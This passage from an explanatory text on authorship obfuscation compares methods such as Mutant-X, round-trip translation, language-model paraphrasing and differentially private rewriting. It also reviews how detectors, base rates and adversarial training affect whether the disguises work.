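JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. The distance is 0 for identical lists and about 1.41 for lists with no trigram in common.

The search stops when the text is as far from the author's other writing as texts by different people usually are. This distance depends on length, because short texts give noisy counts and always look further apart. In the team's training data, the smallest distance between texts by different authors was roughly 1.936 − 0.099 × log₂(length in characters), or 0.75 for a text of 4,096 characters (around 700 words). The typical distance at that length was 0.82, and the team treats this as the threshold for strong obfuscation. Going much further would make the text stand out as unlike anyone's.

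To get there, the program looks for trigrams that are common in the author's other writing and already rare in this text, since removing one of those increases the distance most. Simply cutting them out would wreck the text, so it chooses among edits such as replacing a word, and each edit has a cost that reflects the likely damage to quality. It explores many sequences of edits and estimates what each would cost to finish:

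remaining cost = distance still needed × (cost so far ÷ distance gained so far)

If edits with penalties totalling 6 units have gained 0.03 and the text needs another 0.02, the program estimates that the remaining edits will add 4 units. It favours sequences with a low total penalty, so it aims for a few mild edits. Bevendorff and colleagues report that the program defeated several leading verifiers, including unmasking.

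Some of its edits are easy to spot. In one sample, "oppressive" became "opperss" and "expertise" became "xepertise". Misspelling a word is an easy way to destroy a trigram, so a program that doesn't penalise misspellings heavily enough will produce a lot of them.

### What an evasion score leaves out

In *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022) argue that obfuscators had looked better than they were because their developers tested them on weak attributors, or on the same attributor that guided the search. They repeated the test with an attributor designed to cope with changes of topic. It replaces the letters of less common words with asterisks, leaving mainly function words, punctuation and word lengths, then counts short sequences in the result.

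They compared Mutant-X, the trigram search, and round-trip translation with a modern neural system. They also included a simple method in which BERT, an early language model, fills in randomly deleted words. The table gives results for writers from the 2012 experiment. "Answers kept" is the score from a program that answers questions using the original and the rewrite, then compares the answers. The original scores only 0.68 when compared with itself, so 0.68 is the practical maximum.

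| Obfuscator | Accuracy, 5 authors | Accuracy, 10 authors | METEOR | Answers kept | Uncertainty, 5 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 77.6% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 73.9% |
| Round-trip translation | 84.0% | 64.2% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 82.3% |
| BERT substitution | 91.5% | 78.4% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 80.5% |
| Mutant-X | 86.4% | 73.6% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 72.6% |
| Trigram search | 93.5% | 71.1% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 78.8% |

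Round-trip translation, supposedly a weak baseline, worked best, but whichever method was used, the attributor still picked the right author from five candidates at least 84% of the time. On a second collection, of news articles, no method lowered accuracy by more than four points. The trigram search may work better than these results suggest, because Altakrori and colleagues describe it as a way of imitating a chosen author, and its developers do not present it that way.

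The choice of attributor again mattered more than the choice of obfuscator. Round-trip translation lowered the accuracy of an attributor that used traditional style features from 81% to 60%, but one that counted words and short phrases stayed at 96%. A faithful paraphrase keeps the subject of a text, and some of these writers could probably be recognised by what they wrote about.

The two measures of meaning rank the methods in almost opposite orders. Mutant-X has the best METEOR score but keeps the fewest answers, while round-trip translation has the worst METEOR score but keeps the most. METEOR gives a high score to a rewrite that reuses the original's words, even if the only word changed was the important one, and a low score to a good paraphrase. This weakens the earlier finding that Mutant-X preserves meaning better than round-trip translation. However, the newer comparison used only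 about 40 sentences for each method and no human judges.

Then there is the question of who gets blamed. If Bob's program attributes Alice's letter to a colleague with 95% confidence, Alice has evaded detection at the colleague's expense. If it gives everyone in the company about the same probability, Bob has learned nothing and has no particular reason to accuse anyone. Altakrori and colleagues therefore measure the attributor's uncertainty by its entropy:

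uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂(p) ÷ log₂(number of candidates)

Here p is the probability given to each candidate, and the result runs from 0% for complete certainty to 100% for equal probabilities. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 73%, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 99%. Both attributors would pick the same person, but only the first result would provide much basis for an accusation.

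Round-trip translation raised uncertainty the most in all four of their tests, perhaps because it moves every text towards the same generic style. Mutant-X made the attributor slightly more certain in two of the tests. The differences are modest and are averaged over all the texts. Since the attributor still identified the right author of most texts, the figures mainly measure how far each method weakened correct attributions, and only indirectly how often it would incriminate somebody else.

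Mahmood and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a test of Mutant-X with five authors. For each of three authors, the attributor assigned between 59% and 76% of the successfully disguised texts to the same fourth author, whose style was apparently closest to what random edits tend to produce. When the neural network guided the search instead, the disguised texts were usually attributed to a different author. An innocent person's risk of being blamed therefore depends on who the other candidates are and which attributor the obfuscator used, and the person controls neither.

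### Learned style transfer

A neural network can learn to turn one style into another instead of searching for edits. In a common design, one network rewrites text while a second learns to distinguish the results from genuine writing in the target style, and each improves by training against the other. After training, the first network rewrites a text in a single pass without checking the result. Mahmood and colleagues describe a 2018 system of this type that could hide an author's age reasonably well but lost the text's meaning when used to hide the author's identity, especially in long documents. Such systems also need far more of a writer's earlier text than most people can supply.

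A later system, STEER, works around the shortage by moving a text towards the style of a whole medium, such as Twitter. Kandula, Karakos and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Authorship Privacy*, found that it lowered attribution accuracy by about 30 points for ten essay writers and for ten bloggers. An ordinary paraphrase by Llama-2, a small open language model, lowered accuracy at least as much for both groups and preserved the original meaning much better, with similarity scores of 0.87 and 0.81 compared with STEER's 0.64 and 0.57.

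### Differentially private rewriting

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test. A rewriting method satisfies it if, for any two originals and any possible output, the output is at most e^ε times as likely to come from one original as from the other. With ε = 0, the output would reveal nothing about the original, not even its content. Larger values allow it to reveal more. DP-Prompt applies this idea to paraphrasing by a language model. At each step, it limits how much the model's scores for possible next words can differ, then picks a word partly at random. The user's choice of ε sets the amount of noise, without the use of an attributor.

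The guarantee means little at usable values of ε because they are so large. At ε = 25, it allows one original to be up to e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely as another to have produced a given output. Any protection at that level comes from the garbling of the text.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the garbling with posts by ten bloggers, as part of a comparison of several methods. The attributor had trained on the bloggers' undisguised posts. Similarity measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original, with a maximum of 1. Perplexity measures how hard the wording is for another language model to predict, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

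| Method | Attribution F1 | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 66.5 | 1.00 | 41 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 25 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 100 | 58.1 | 0.81 | 928 |
| ALISON | 29.5 | 0.70 | 368 |
| Llama 3.2, plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.75 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2, "neutral style" | 24.1 | 0.69 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2, style profile | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 |
| MiniCPM3, style profile | 49.5 | 0.82 | 62 |

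At ε = 25 the authors are well hidden, but the text is unusable. Raising ε to 100 removes nearly all of the protection, and the text still lacks most of its fluency.

### Rewriting by language models

Language models made fluent rewriting easy, and the early systems built around them tried to control it. JAMDEC (2024) uses small models to generate new versions of a text under constraints on the wording. Kandula and colleagues report that it lowered attribution accuracy by 41 points on essays and 32 on blogs. StyleRemix (2024) has separate add-on modules for seven aspects of style, including formality, length and directness, and combines those that suit the author. ALISON uses its own attributor to find the phrases that reveal most about an author, then replaces them. It works, as the table above shows, but makes the text considerably less fluent.

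Asking a model to paraphrase a text was competitive with these more elaborate methods. In Kandula and colleagues' tests on blogs, one pass through Llama-2 lowered the attributor's accuracy by 49 points, compared with 44 for Mutant-X, even though the attributor came from the Mutant-X study. A second pass through Llama-2 hid authorship better in the essays but worse in the blogs.

Khan and colleagues tried to improve on the plain paraphrase by telling the model what to hide. The model first describes the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five samples of the author's writing, then rewrites the text once to suppress those habits. This hid the bloggers better than a plain paraphrase, but no better than an instruction to write in a neutral style, with no description of the author. Wang's result with the bare instruction to "write differently" is consistent with this. On a second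 collection, of short reviews, including the description worked only slightly better than the neutral instruction.

In the table, the language-model rewrites that hide the author best also stray furthest from the original's meaning. One blogger had read an article "on human stupidity", which the profile-guided rewrite changed to a piece "about human behavior patterns". Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower attribution score can reflect lost content as well as a hidden style. An attributor that recognizes this blogger by complaints about stupidity will miss them after the rewrite, even if the sentence rhythm is unchanged. Attributors trained on the rewrites also recover some of their lost accuracy.

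Paraphrasing by a language model hides some writers much better than others. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, trained a separate verifier for each of 25 reviewers and bloggers, then had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 paraphrase their texts. The average F1 score of the stronger verifiers fell from 0.94 to 0.63 with GPT-4 and to 0.50 with Llama. For one film reviewer, Llama lowered the score from 0.99 to zero, but for another only from 0.98 to 0.84. With GPT-4, some reviewers' scores hardly changed. Writers can't tell how well a paraphrase hides them unless they have a verifier to test it on. Shokri and colleagues reduced the gap between writers somewhat by finding the feature that most gave each one away and asking the model to change it. They did not measure how well the paraphrases preserved meaning, so Llama may have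 outperformed GPT-4 by straying further from the original texts.

*Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) used language models both to disguise authorship and to verify it. OpenAI's o3-mini verified authorship with 89% accuracy on undisguised text. When its only sample of an author was a text disguised by DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 62%, depending on the collection of texts. With disguises by Gemini 2.0, it was between 60% and 76%. The study also found that a model asked to imitate the author could partly undo a disguise over repeated rounds. The rewriting models in all these studies date from early 2025 or before, and the attribution systems were mostly conventional classifiers, which are easier to evade than the newest language models.

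### One sentence, three rewrites

Altakrori and colleagues include a nine-word sentence about Cuba among their examples of round-trip translation. The table shows their real output between two made-up versions, one with the kind of edits the trigram search makes and one that a language model might write.

| Version | Original words kept | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over half of Cuba's doctors left during the revolution. | 9 | – |
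| Ovre half of Cuba's doctors left during the revolution! | 8 | Same meaning, but looks careless |
| More than half of the Cuban doctors were abandoned during the revolution. | 6 | Reads well, but reverses who left whom |
| Most Cuban physicians emigrated once the revolution began. | 2 | Reads well, but is more specific than the original |

The misspelled version changes a few trigrams but leaves "of", "during" and "the" intact, so it would barely affect an attributor that counts function words. The translation changes more, but it introduces a factual error that a reader would have no reason to suspect. The full rewrite removes nearly everything an attributor could count, but it adds a claim that the original never made, that the doctors had left the country. All three versions are still about Cuban doctors, which may be enough to identify the author if only one candidate writes about them.

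## How a disguise becomes detectable

A rewriter that has to preserve a text's meaning can make only a few kinds of changes, such as swapping words for synonyms, splitting or merging sentences, expanding contractions and dropping asides. Hiding an author takes many such changes, and a given person or program tends to make the same ones regardless of who wrote the original. Each change is common on its own, since plenty of people write "do not" or prefer "purchase" to "buy". A text with no contractions, no asides and a dozen words that don't quite fit their sentences is more unusual, and other texts from the same rewriter will be unusual in the same way.

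An examiner can exploit this without knowing who the author is, by comparing the text with ordinary writing and with other disguised texts. Comparing it with the author's usual style would require a suspect and samples of the suspect's writing.

### Disguise by hand

Two studies from 2012 looked for a common pattern in the essays that participants had disguised for Brennan and Greenstadt's experiments. *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (Juola, 2012) used the published essays of 12 participants and passages from *The Road*, for a total of 126 undisguised texts and 24 attempts at obfuscation or imitation. Juola set aside three participants' texts for testing, then labelled each one honest or deceptive to match the remaining text with the most similar three-character sequences. This method recognised five of the six disguised texts, including all three imitations, and 22 of the 28 honest ones.

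The participants had apparently disguised their writing in similar ways. When one of them imitated McCarthy, the result was closer to another participant's disguised writing than to McCarthy's own. Juola suggested that the 12 people shared a fairly uniform "sense of 'the other'", an idea of what someone else's writing would look like.

The larger study, *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* by Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt, used texts by 68 participants. A support vector machine with 707 features classified passages as ordinary, obfuscated or imitated. It correctly identified 86% of the obfuscated passages, 83% of the imitations and 98.5% of the ordinary passages. The study's main reported figure, an average F1 score of 96.6%, is less informative because most of the passages were ordinary. A classifier using only nine features had an average F1 score of 89%, even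 though it identified just a third of the obfuscated passages.

Both studies are limited by the original experiments, in which all the obfuscated passages were about neighbourhoods and no control group wrote undisguised passages on the same subject. Afroz and colleagues found that the obfuscated passages contained more uses of "I", "my", "there" and "are", and that "near" was one of the words that best distinguished them. People describing where they live would use those words anyway. The team replied that the classifier did as well without features tied to content, and that most of its best features were function words. But function words also vary with genre, so the reply only partly answers the objection. Words such as "cuz", "alot", "thats" and "tons" also distinguished the obfuscated passages, and these are harder to attribute to the subject. They fit the participants' own account of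 having "dumbed down" their writing, though the online participants, who were paid five dollars, might also have used them because they were writing quickly.

Afroz and colleagues also tested their classifier on work by better imitators, the winning entries in Hemingway and Faulkner parody contests. When trained on the McCarthy imitations, it detected only 57% of the winning entries, while a classifier trained on other contest texts detected 94%. Much of what the first classifier had learned was evidently specific to amateurs imitating one novel.

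The classifier did even worse on a hoax that had gone on for years. Thomas MacMaster, an American, wrote the blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus* as a Syrian woman called Amina Arraf, a character he had been playing online since 2006. The classifier flagged 35 passages from the blog, or 14%. An ordinary attributor did better, assigning 54% of the passages to MacMaster. After years of practice, his prose as Amina no longer resembled a hasty disguise, but it still showed his own writing habits.

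These failures fit the conclusion of *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019), a review of studies of deceptive text in general. Features that revealed deception in one collection often failed in collections on other subjects, and Gröndahl and Asokan doubt that deception itself leaves any trace in style that is independent of content. A detector of disguise may therefore need some information about how the text was disguised. This is easier when software did the disguising, because a program is more consistent than a person.

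### The marks of a translation engine

Round-trip translation gives an early example. In *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute*, Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012) used Google's and Bing's translators to send 126 undisguised texts from the same collection through German, Japanese, or both, and back to English. They then trained a classifier to identify which engine had translated each text. Because both engines had translated the same texts, the classifier could not succeed by recognising their topics, as the detectors of manual disguise might have done.

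The classifier was right for 91% of the texts translated through German and 99% of those translated through Japanese, compared with 50% for guessing. Caliskan and Greenstadt conclude that an engine's trace grows stronger with each extra translation, but their figures offer little support for this. Adding German to the Japanese route raised accuracy only from 98.80% to 98.81%, so the choice of language seems to have mattered more than the number of steps.

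The translations did not hide the authors very well either. With 13 candidates, an attributor still named the right one for 92% of the translated texts, compared with 98% of the originals. Function words helped to reveal the engine, but they also carried traces of the author, since leaving them out made authors harder to identify. A writer who relied on these engines would therefore have added evidence of the engine without removing the evidence of who wrote the text. Juola did not know whether Anonymouth would leave "toolmarks" of this kind, but described that as a worst case because the marks could narrow a search to the few people who had the program.

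Those engines were statistical systems that produced clumsy English, and the neural systems that replaced them are more fluent. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (Nguyen-Son, Thao et al., 2019) tested for neural translation by translating the suspect text once more and measuring how much it changed. Text that has already been through a translator tends to change less the next time. The test identified round-trip translations with 83% accuracy, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. It works best if the examiner has the translator that was used on the text. *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation* (Nguyen-Son, Thao et al., 2021) reported that detectors built around one translator fail on text from an unfamiliar one.

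In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained classifiers to tell machine translations from human ones. The classifiers were accurate on legislation translated by the systems they had trained on, but missed many more machine translations when the system or the subject was new. They did considerably better when given a few sentences at a time instead of one.

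The team also asked three general-purpose models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, to make the same judgement without training. On English versions of EU legislation, the models labelled between 16% and 23% of the machine translations as machine-made, but also between 26% and 32% of the human ones. Reversing their answers would have been more accurate, perhaps because official legal translation is stiffer than anything a current model produces. Poor translations were the easiest to identify. Distinguishing machine from human translation is harder than recognising a round trip, since human translations also differ from text originally written in English, but the results suggest that much of the signal that used to reveal machine translation came from bad English.

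### Measuring smoothness

Clumsy wording is a useful signal because it isn't specific to any one obfuscation program. In their 2020 study, Mahmood and colleagues turned it into a general test for disguise. They reason that an obfuscator usually picks a new word because it resembles the old one, while a writer picks words to suit the sentence. "Powerful" is a fair synonym for "strong", but people say "strong tea", not "powerful tea". The study calls text smooth when most of its words are likely in their context, and poorly chosen synonyms make it less smooth.

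The first step is to get each word's likelihood from a language model. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, estimates a word's probability from the words before it, while BERT uses the words on both sides. Either model can also rank the word against the rest of its vocabulary, from most to least likely. Mutant-X changed "a group" to "a organization", a phrase almost no writer would use, so a language model would give "organization" a low probability and a poor rank there.

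The next step turns these values into a profile of the whole text. One method sorts the words into bins by rank and records the share of words in each. Suppose that in a 100-word passage, 70 words are among the model's ten most likely guesses, 20 rank between 11 and 100, and ten rank lower. If an obfuscator replaces ten of the first group with odd synonyms, the counts become 60, 20 and 20. Changing a tenth of the words has doubled the number of surprising ones. The real effect may be larger, because a strange word also makes its neighbours harder to predict.

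The other kind of profile is a picture of a curve. The program sorts the likelihoods from highest to lowest, plots them, and passes the image to VGG-19, a neural network trained to recognise photographs, which converts the curve's shape into a list of numbers. A steep fall means the text contains relatively few likely words.

Finally, a classifier learns to separate the profiles of disguised texts from those of undisguised ones. Mahmood and colleagues combined four language models (two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT), two measures of likelihood, four kinds of profile (three bin sizes and the picture) and five kinds of classifier, for a total of 160 detectors. None of the profiles records which words a text contains or in what order, so the classifier can't learn to associate disguise with a topic, such as neighbourhoods. However, a genre that is naturally rough could still mislead it.

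### What the detectors caught

Mahmood and colleagues used two collections of texts, essays from the 2012 experiment and blog posts, each by ten authors. They ran the texts through three of the obfuscators from the previous section: Mutant-X, the averaging rules and the simplification program. They trained each detector on texts by five of the authors and tested it on texts by the other five, adding undisguised texts until these made up roughly 85% to 90% of each set. They also tested the detectors separately on the disguised texts that had evaded attribution, meaning that a random forest with stylometric features no longer attributed them to the right author.

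The table shows the best of the 160 detectors for each test, followed by the F1 scores of the two methods that had worked on manual disguise: Afroz and colleagues' Writeprints features and Juola's three-character sequences.

| Test | Disguised texts | Undisguised texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Writeprints F1 | Three-character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, all disguised | 47 | 268 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
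| Essays, evaded | 30 | 235 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Blogs, all disguised | 277 | 1,900 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Blogs, evaded | 113 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The older methods did much worse than the smoothness detectors. An obfuscator leaves much of the author's text in place, so its changes are mixed with each author's own style. Smoothness varies less between authors, at least in formal prose. Mahmood and colleagues think obfuscation was harder to detect in the blogs because bloggers' undisguised writing is already uneven.

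The best scores are inflated because they come from the detectors that did best out of 160, chosen after the results were known. Half of the detectors scored above 0.72 and a quarter scored 0.52 or less, and a different combination did best on each test. Mahmood and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that a determined examiner would try all the alternatives. But an examiner would have to choose a detector using texts already known to be disguised or not, and it would probably do somewhat worse on new texts.

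Texts that had evaded attribution were easier to spot than disguised texts in general. Mahmood and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a text has to change by a certain amount before it is attributed to somebody else, and that texts changed that much had probably lost more of their smoothness. The essays are weak evidence for it, since the detection rates were close, at 27 of 30 evading texts and 40 of 47 disguised ones. The blogs are better evidence, because the best detectors caught 83% of the evading texts and 71% of all the disguised ones, while wrongly flagging about 2% of undisguised posts in both tests.

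The evaded group may have been easier to detect partly because it contained more simplified texts. In the earlier tests, simplification evaded a random forest more often than the averaging rules did, and this study used a random forest to determine which texts counted as evaded. Simplification was also by far the easiest disguise to detect. On the essays, the detectors missed an average of 7% of the simplified texts, 48% of those changed by the averaging rules and 72% of those changed by Mutant-X.

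The 72% should give users of Mutant-X little comfort. It is an average that evidently includes weak detectors, since the best one missed only 15% of all the disguised essays. It also comes from a small sample of 29 Mutant-X essays, split between training and testing. And Mutant-X stays inconspicuous partly because it stops as soon as the attributor guiding it fails. Making it continue until several attributors failed would presumably make the disguise easier to detect.

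### When disguise is rare

About one in eight blog posts in the main test was disguised. Mahmood and colleagues had no real-world rate to match, because they knew of no one using automatic obfuscators outside research. The share must be far smaller in most collections, and a detector's precision depends on that share.

The best detector for blogs had a recall of 0.71, so it caught about 197 of the 277 disguised posts. Its precision was 0.85, which implies about 35 false alarms among the 1,900 undisguised posts, a false positive rate of 1.8%.

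Now suppose that the same detector examines 10,000 posts and that 1% of them are disguised. It catches 71 of the 100 disguised posts and wrongly flags about 181 of the other 9,900. Of the 252 flagged posts, only 28% are really disguised. In general, with the base rate as the share of all texts that are disguised:

precision = recall × base rate ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

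The table applies this to three of the detectors. The last three columns show the share of flagged texts that would really be disguised at each base rate.

| Detector | Disguised texts caught | Innocent texts flagged | 10% disguised | 1% disguised | 0.1% disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juola, manual disguise | 83% | 21% | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Afroz and colleagues, manual obfuscation | 86% | 1.5% | 86% | 37% | 5% |
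| Mahmood and colleagues, blogs | 71% | 1.8% | 81% | 28% | 4% |

Improving recall would barely help. If the blog detector caught every disguised post but still flagged 1.8% of undisguised ones, its precision at a base rate of 1% would rise only to 36%. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct at the same base rate and its existing recall, it would need a false positive rate of 0.08%, or about one undisguised post in 1,250. A test with 1,900 undisguised posts is too small to establish a rate that low, because it would produce only one or two false alarms on average.

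The best detector made no false accusations on the essays, so its precision was 1.00, but 268 undisguised essays are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 1.1%. At that rate, if 1% of essays were disguised, more than half of the detector's accusations would be wrong.

False alarms are probably more common for some people than for others. A smoothness detector reacts to unexpected words, and some people use more of them because they're writing in a second language, make a lot of typing errors or like odd words. Checking several texts by the same person would then repeat the mistake instead of correcting it. A flag is a better reason to look more closely than to accuse somebody. Examiners can rarely compare a text before and after it was disguised, as researchers can with software disguises in the laboratory, because they don't have the original.

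### When a language model does the rewriting

Language models remove the weakness that this test relies on. They choose words that are likely in context, and a smoothness detector measures that likelihood. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, Llama's neutral-style rewrites had almost the same perplexity as the bloggers' original posts, while ALISON's had about nine times as much. A detector that looked for rough text would easily flag ALISON's rewrites but would have very little basis for flagging Llama's.

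A model can also make text too predictable. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found that original research abstracts averaged 43, while text by a LLaMA model averaged 18 in one task and 25 in the other. The pattern is not universal, since LLaDA, a model with a different design, averaged 45 in the first task and 17 in the second.

*Spotting AI's Touch* (2024) examined texts in which a language model had paraphrased only some passages. The perplexity of those passages clustered around 12, whether a person or a machine had written the original. Like earlier rewriters, the model pushes every text in the same direction, here towards uniformly predictable wording. An average over a whole document can conceal a thoroughly rewritten paragraph. By the study's measure of how far two distributions differ, the paraphrased passages differed from their originals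 about 30 times as much as the complete texts did from theirs.

Research on obfuscation has not always treated such traces as a failure. *The Case for Being Average* (2017), which describes the averaging rules, adopts PAN's goal that a disguised text be inconspicuous, but reports that its own system lagged behind on this. *JAMDEC* (2024) aims to hide the style, preserve the content and keep the language fluent. Being fluent is a lower standard than being inconspicuous, because a fluent text can still be recognisable as the work of a particular kind of program.

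The closest recent tests of detection concern ordinary AI editing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had three language models edit 1,000 human texts in response to 31 prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of editing, including paraphrasing and tone, but not hiding an author. The clearest effect was that content words, such as nouns and verbs, became less common relative to function words. The average fall was about three times the standard deviation of the changes, so nearly all of the texts must have changed in this direction.

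A detector without the originals could make only limited use of this. Shan and colleagues' classifier used 14 features of style, including the share of content words, to tell edited texts from unedited ones, and had an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen edited text a higher score than a randomly chosen unedited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shift in content words is obvious when the two versions of a text are compared, but writers differ so much in how many they use that one writer's edited text can look like another's unedited text.

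Neural detectors find more. EditLens, a network trained to recognise AI editing, reached an AUC of 0.97 on the same texts and caught 91% of the edited ones with a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of texts were edited by AI, about five of every six accusations would still be wrong. *MixDetect* (2026) scores individual words for AI editing and reports that its overall score hardly changes when one person edits another's text, which suggests that it doesn't just detect revision in general. The newest general-purpose models also recognise most human texts that a model has polished, and Desai and colleagues found that these models produced very few false positives.

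None of this work directly repeats the 2020 test on modern disguises. Desai and colleagues asked a model to rewrite texts to make their authors harder to identify, but they tested whether other models could still name the authors and did not report whether the rewriting was noticeable. Given the results on ordinary editing, a good detector would probably notice it, but it is less clear what the examiner could conclude from that.

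When Mahmood and colleagues tested their detectors, hardly anyone would have run a text through an obfuscator without wanting to hide. People now routinely use language models for spelling, tone and translation. Desai and colleagues gathered 1,559 public peer reviews in autumn 2026, and the detector Pangram labelled 49% of them as AI-generated. Suppose that out of 100 employees, 30 have a model polish their writing and one uses the same model to hide. A detector that identified model use perfectly would flag all 31, so more accurate detection can't separate the one person who is hiding from the 30 who aren't.

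In 2012, Juola compared disguised writing to encrypted email, which attracted suspicion because few people used it. Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, had hoped that everyone would encrypt everything so that nobody would stand out. AI editing is now common enough to give Alice some of that protection, but it gives none to a student whose school forbids AI help.

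## What changes when the detector learns from the disguises

If Bob can get a copy of the obfuscator he suspects Alice of using, he can run writing by each member of his staff through it and train his attributor on the results, labeled with who wrote each one. This is called adversarial training. It teaches the attributor which writing habits survive the disguise, but it does not reverse the disguise. For example, if the program expands every contraction, the rate of "don't" no longer separates one writer from another, so the attributor has to rely on features the program leaves unchanged.

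### Training on the right program

Zhai and colleagues measured how much accuracy Bob can recover in this way. They divided 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers into 80 for training and 20 for testing, and disguised them with two programs, the rule-based simplifier from PAN's 2017 competition and Mutant-X guided by a random forest. They then trained the same kind of forest on different mixtures of posts, using 1,200 posts each time so that every version of the attributor had the same number to learn from. The table shows the percentage of test posts that each version attributed to the right blogger.

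| Training posts | Undisguised test posts | Simplified test posts | Mutant-X test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Simplified | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Simplified and Mutant-X | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All three kinds | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

The accuracy of the forest trained only on undisguised posts fell from 76.7% to an average of 47.5% when the posts were disguised. Training on equal numbers of posts from both programs raised the average to 66.4%. If Bob knows which program Alice used and trains only on its output, the average is about 72%, which recovers about 84% of the accuracy lost to the disguises. (The study's text gives 71.1%, but the figures in its table, 68.6% and 75.7%, average 72.2%.)

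To use that knowledge, Bob needs a tool that can identify which program produced a text. Zhai and colleagues assumed somebody would build one. Caliskan and Greenstadt were able to tell Google's translations from Bing's, which suggests that such a tool is feasible, at least when there are few programs to choose from.

The benefit of training on simplified posts varied between bloggers. The forest identified every simplified post by one blogger even without this training, and never identified more than 35% of another's. For a third blogger, the training raised accuracy on the 20 test posts from 45% to 80%.

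Learning the disguise may explain less of the recovery against Mutant-X than it seems to. Training a random forest involves chance, so two forests trained on the same texts differ slightly. In their study of paraphrasing, Gröndahl and Asokan used Mutant-X on documents by five of the 2012 essay writers. Of the resulting documents, 60% fooled the forest that had guided the search, but only 17% fooled a new forest trained on the same undisguised documents as the first. Bob could have undone most of the disguise by retraining his attributor on those undisguised documents, even if he didn't know about Mutant-X.

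Zhai and colleagues did not test a new forest trained only on undisguised posts, so their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from retraining alone. Some of it may have, because training on simplified posts, which contain none of Mutant-X's word swaps, still raised accuracy on Mutant-X posts by 13 points. They attribute this to training on noisy text, which is also possible. The simplifier provides clearer evidence that adversarial training helps. It never consults an attributor, so switching to a new forest should not by itself change how often it succeeds. Training on its output recovered 18 of the 26 points of accuracy it had removed.

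### Training on the wrong program

Bob gains much less if he guesses the wrong obfuscator. A forest trained on Mutant-X posts identified 48.5% of simplified posts, compared with 50.7% for a forest with no adversarial training. This contradicts Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that training on disguised documents "always tends to benefit the attribution accuracy". They averaged the accuracy for the two wrong guesses, which gives 52.9%, so the gain against Mutant-X hid the loss against the simplifier.

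The loss is about seven of 300 posts and could be due to chance. But the result does show that training on one program's output can be useless against another's. Mutant-X mostly swaps words one at a time, so its output gives an attributor few examples of text with whole phrases missing. Averaged over both wrong guesses, training recovered less than a fifth of the lost accuracy.

If Bob isn't sure which program was used, he should therefore train on several. By these figures, training on a single program is better only if he is at least 70% sure that it is the right one. But even the mixed training was tested under favourable conditions, because the mixture always included the program that had disguised the test posts. The study had only two obfuscators, so it could not test a mixture against a program outside it, which is the situation Bob faces when somebody releases a new one.

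### The cost to undisguised text

An attributor that has learned from disguised text can do worse on ordinary text. When Zhai and colleagues trained the forest on all three kinds of post, its accuracy on undisguised posts fell from 76.7% to 66.3%, or about 31 more wrong attributions in 300. In return, its average accuracy on disguised posts rose by 17.5 points. If Bob used this forest for everything, he would come out ahead only if at least 37% of the texts were disguised:

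10.4 × (1 − share disguised) = 17.5 × share disguised

He could do better by keeping two attributors and using an obfuscation detector to pick one for each post. Suppose he uses the best blog detector from the 2020 study by Mahmood and colleagues, which caught 71% of disguised posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the others. If he sends flagged posts to the forest trained on both disguises and the rest to the ordinary one, accuracy on disguised posts rises from 47.5% to about 61%, while accuracy on undisguised posts falls by less than 0.2 points. Overall accuracy improves once about 1% of posts are disguised.

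This estimate combines two studies and assumes that the posts the detector misses are as easy to attribute as those it catches. Still, it shows that a detector too unreliable to justify accusations can be useful. At a base rate of 1%, most of its flags would be false, but a false flag would only send an undisguised post to a slightly less accurate attributor.

The ten-point loss may also be larger than necessary. Zhai and colleagues kept the training set at 1,200 posts, so they removed undisguised posts as they added disguised ones, until only a third of the set was undisguised. Bob has no reason to discard undisguised posts. Gröndahl and Asokan kept all the undisguised text in their set, which came from five bloggers, and added disguised text to it. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 63% on disguised sentences and stayed at 71% on undisguised ones. They used a neural network and classified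 single sentences, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that most of the loss is avoidable.

### Disguises that work on only one attributor

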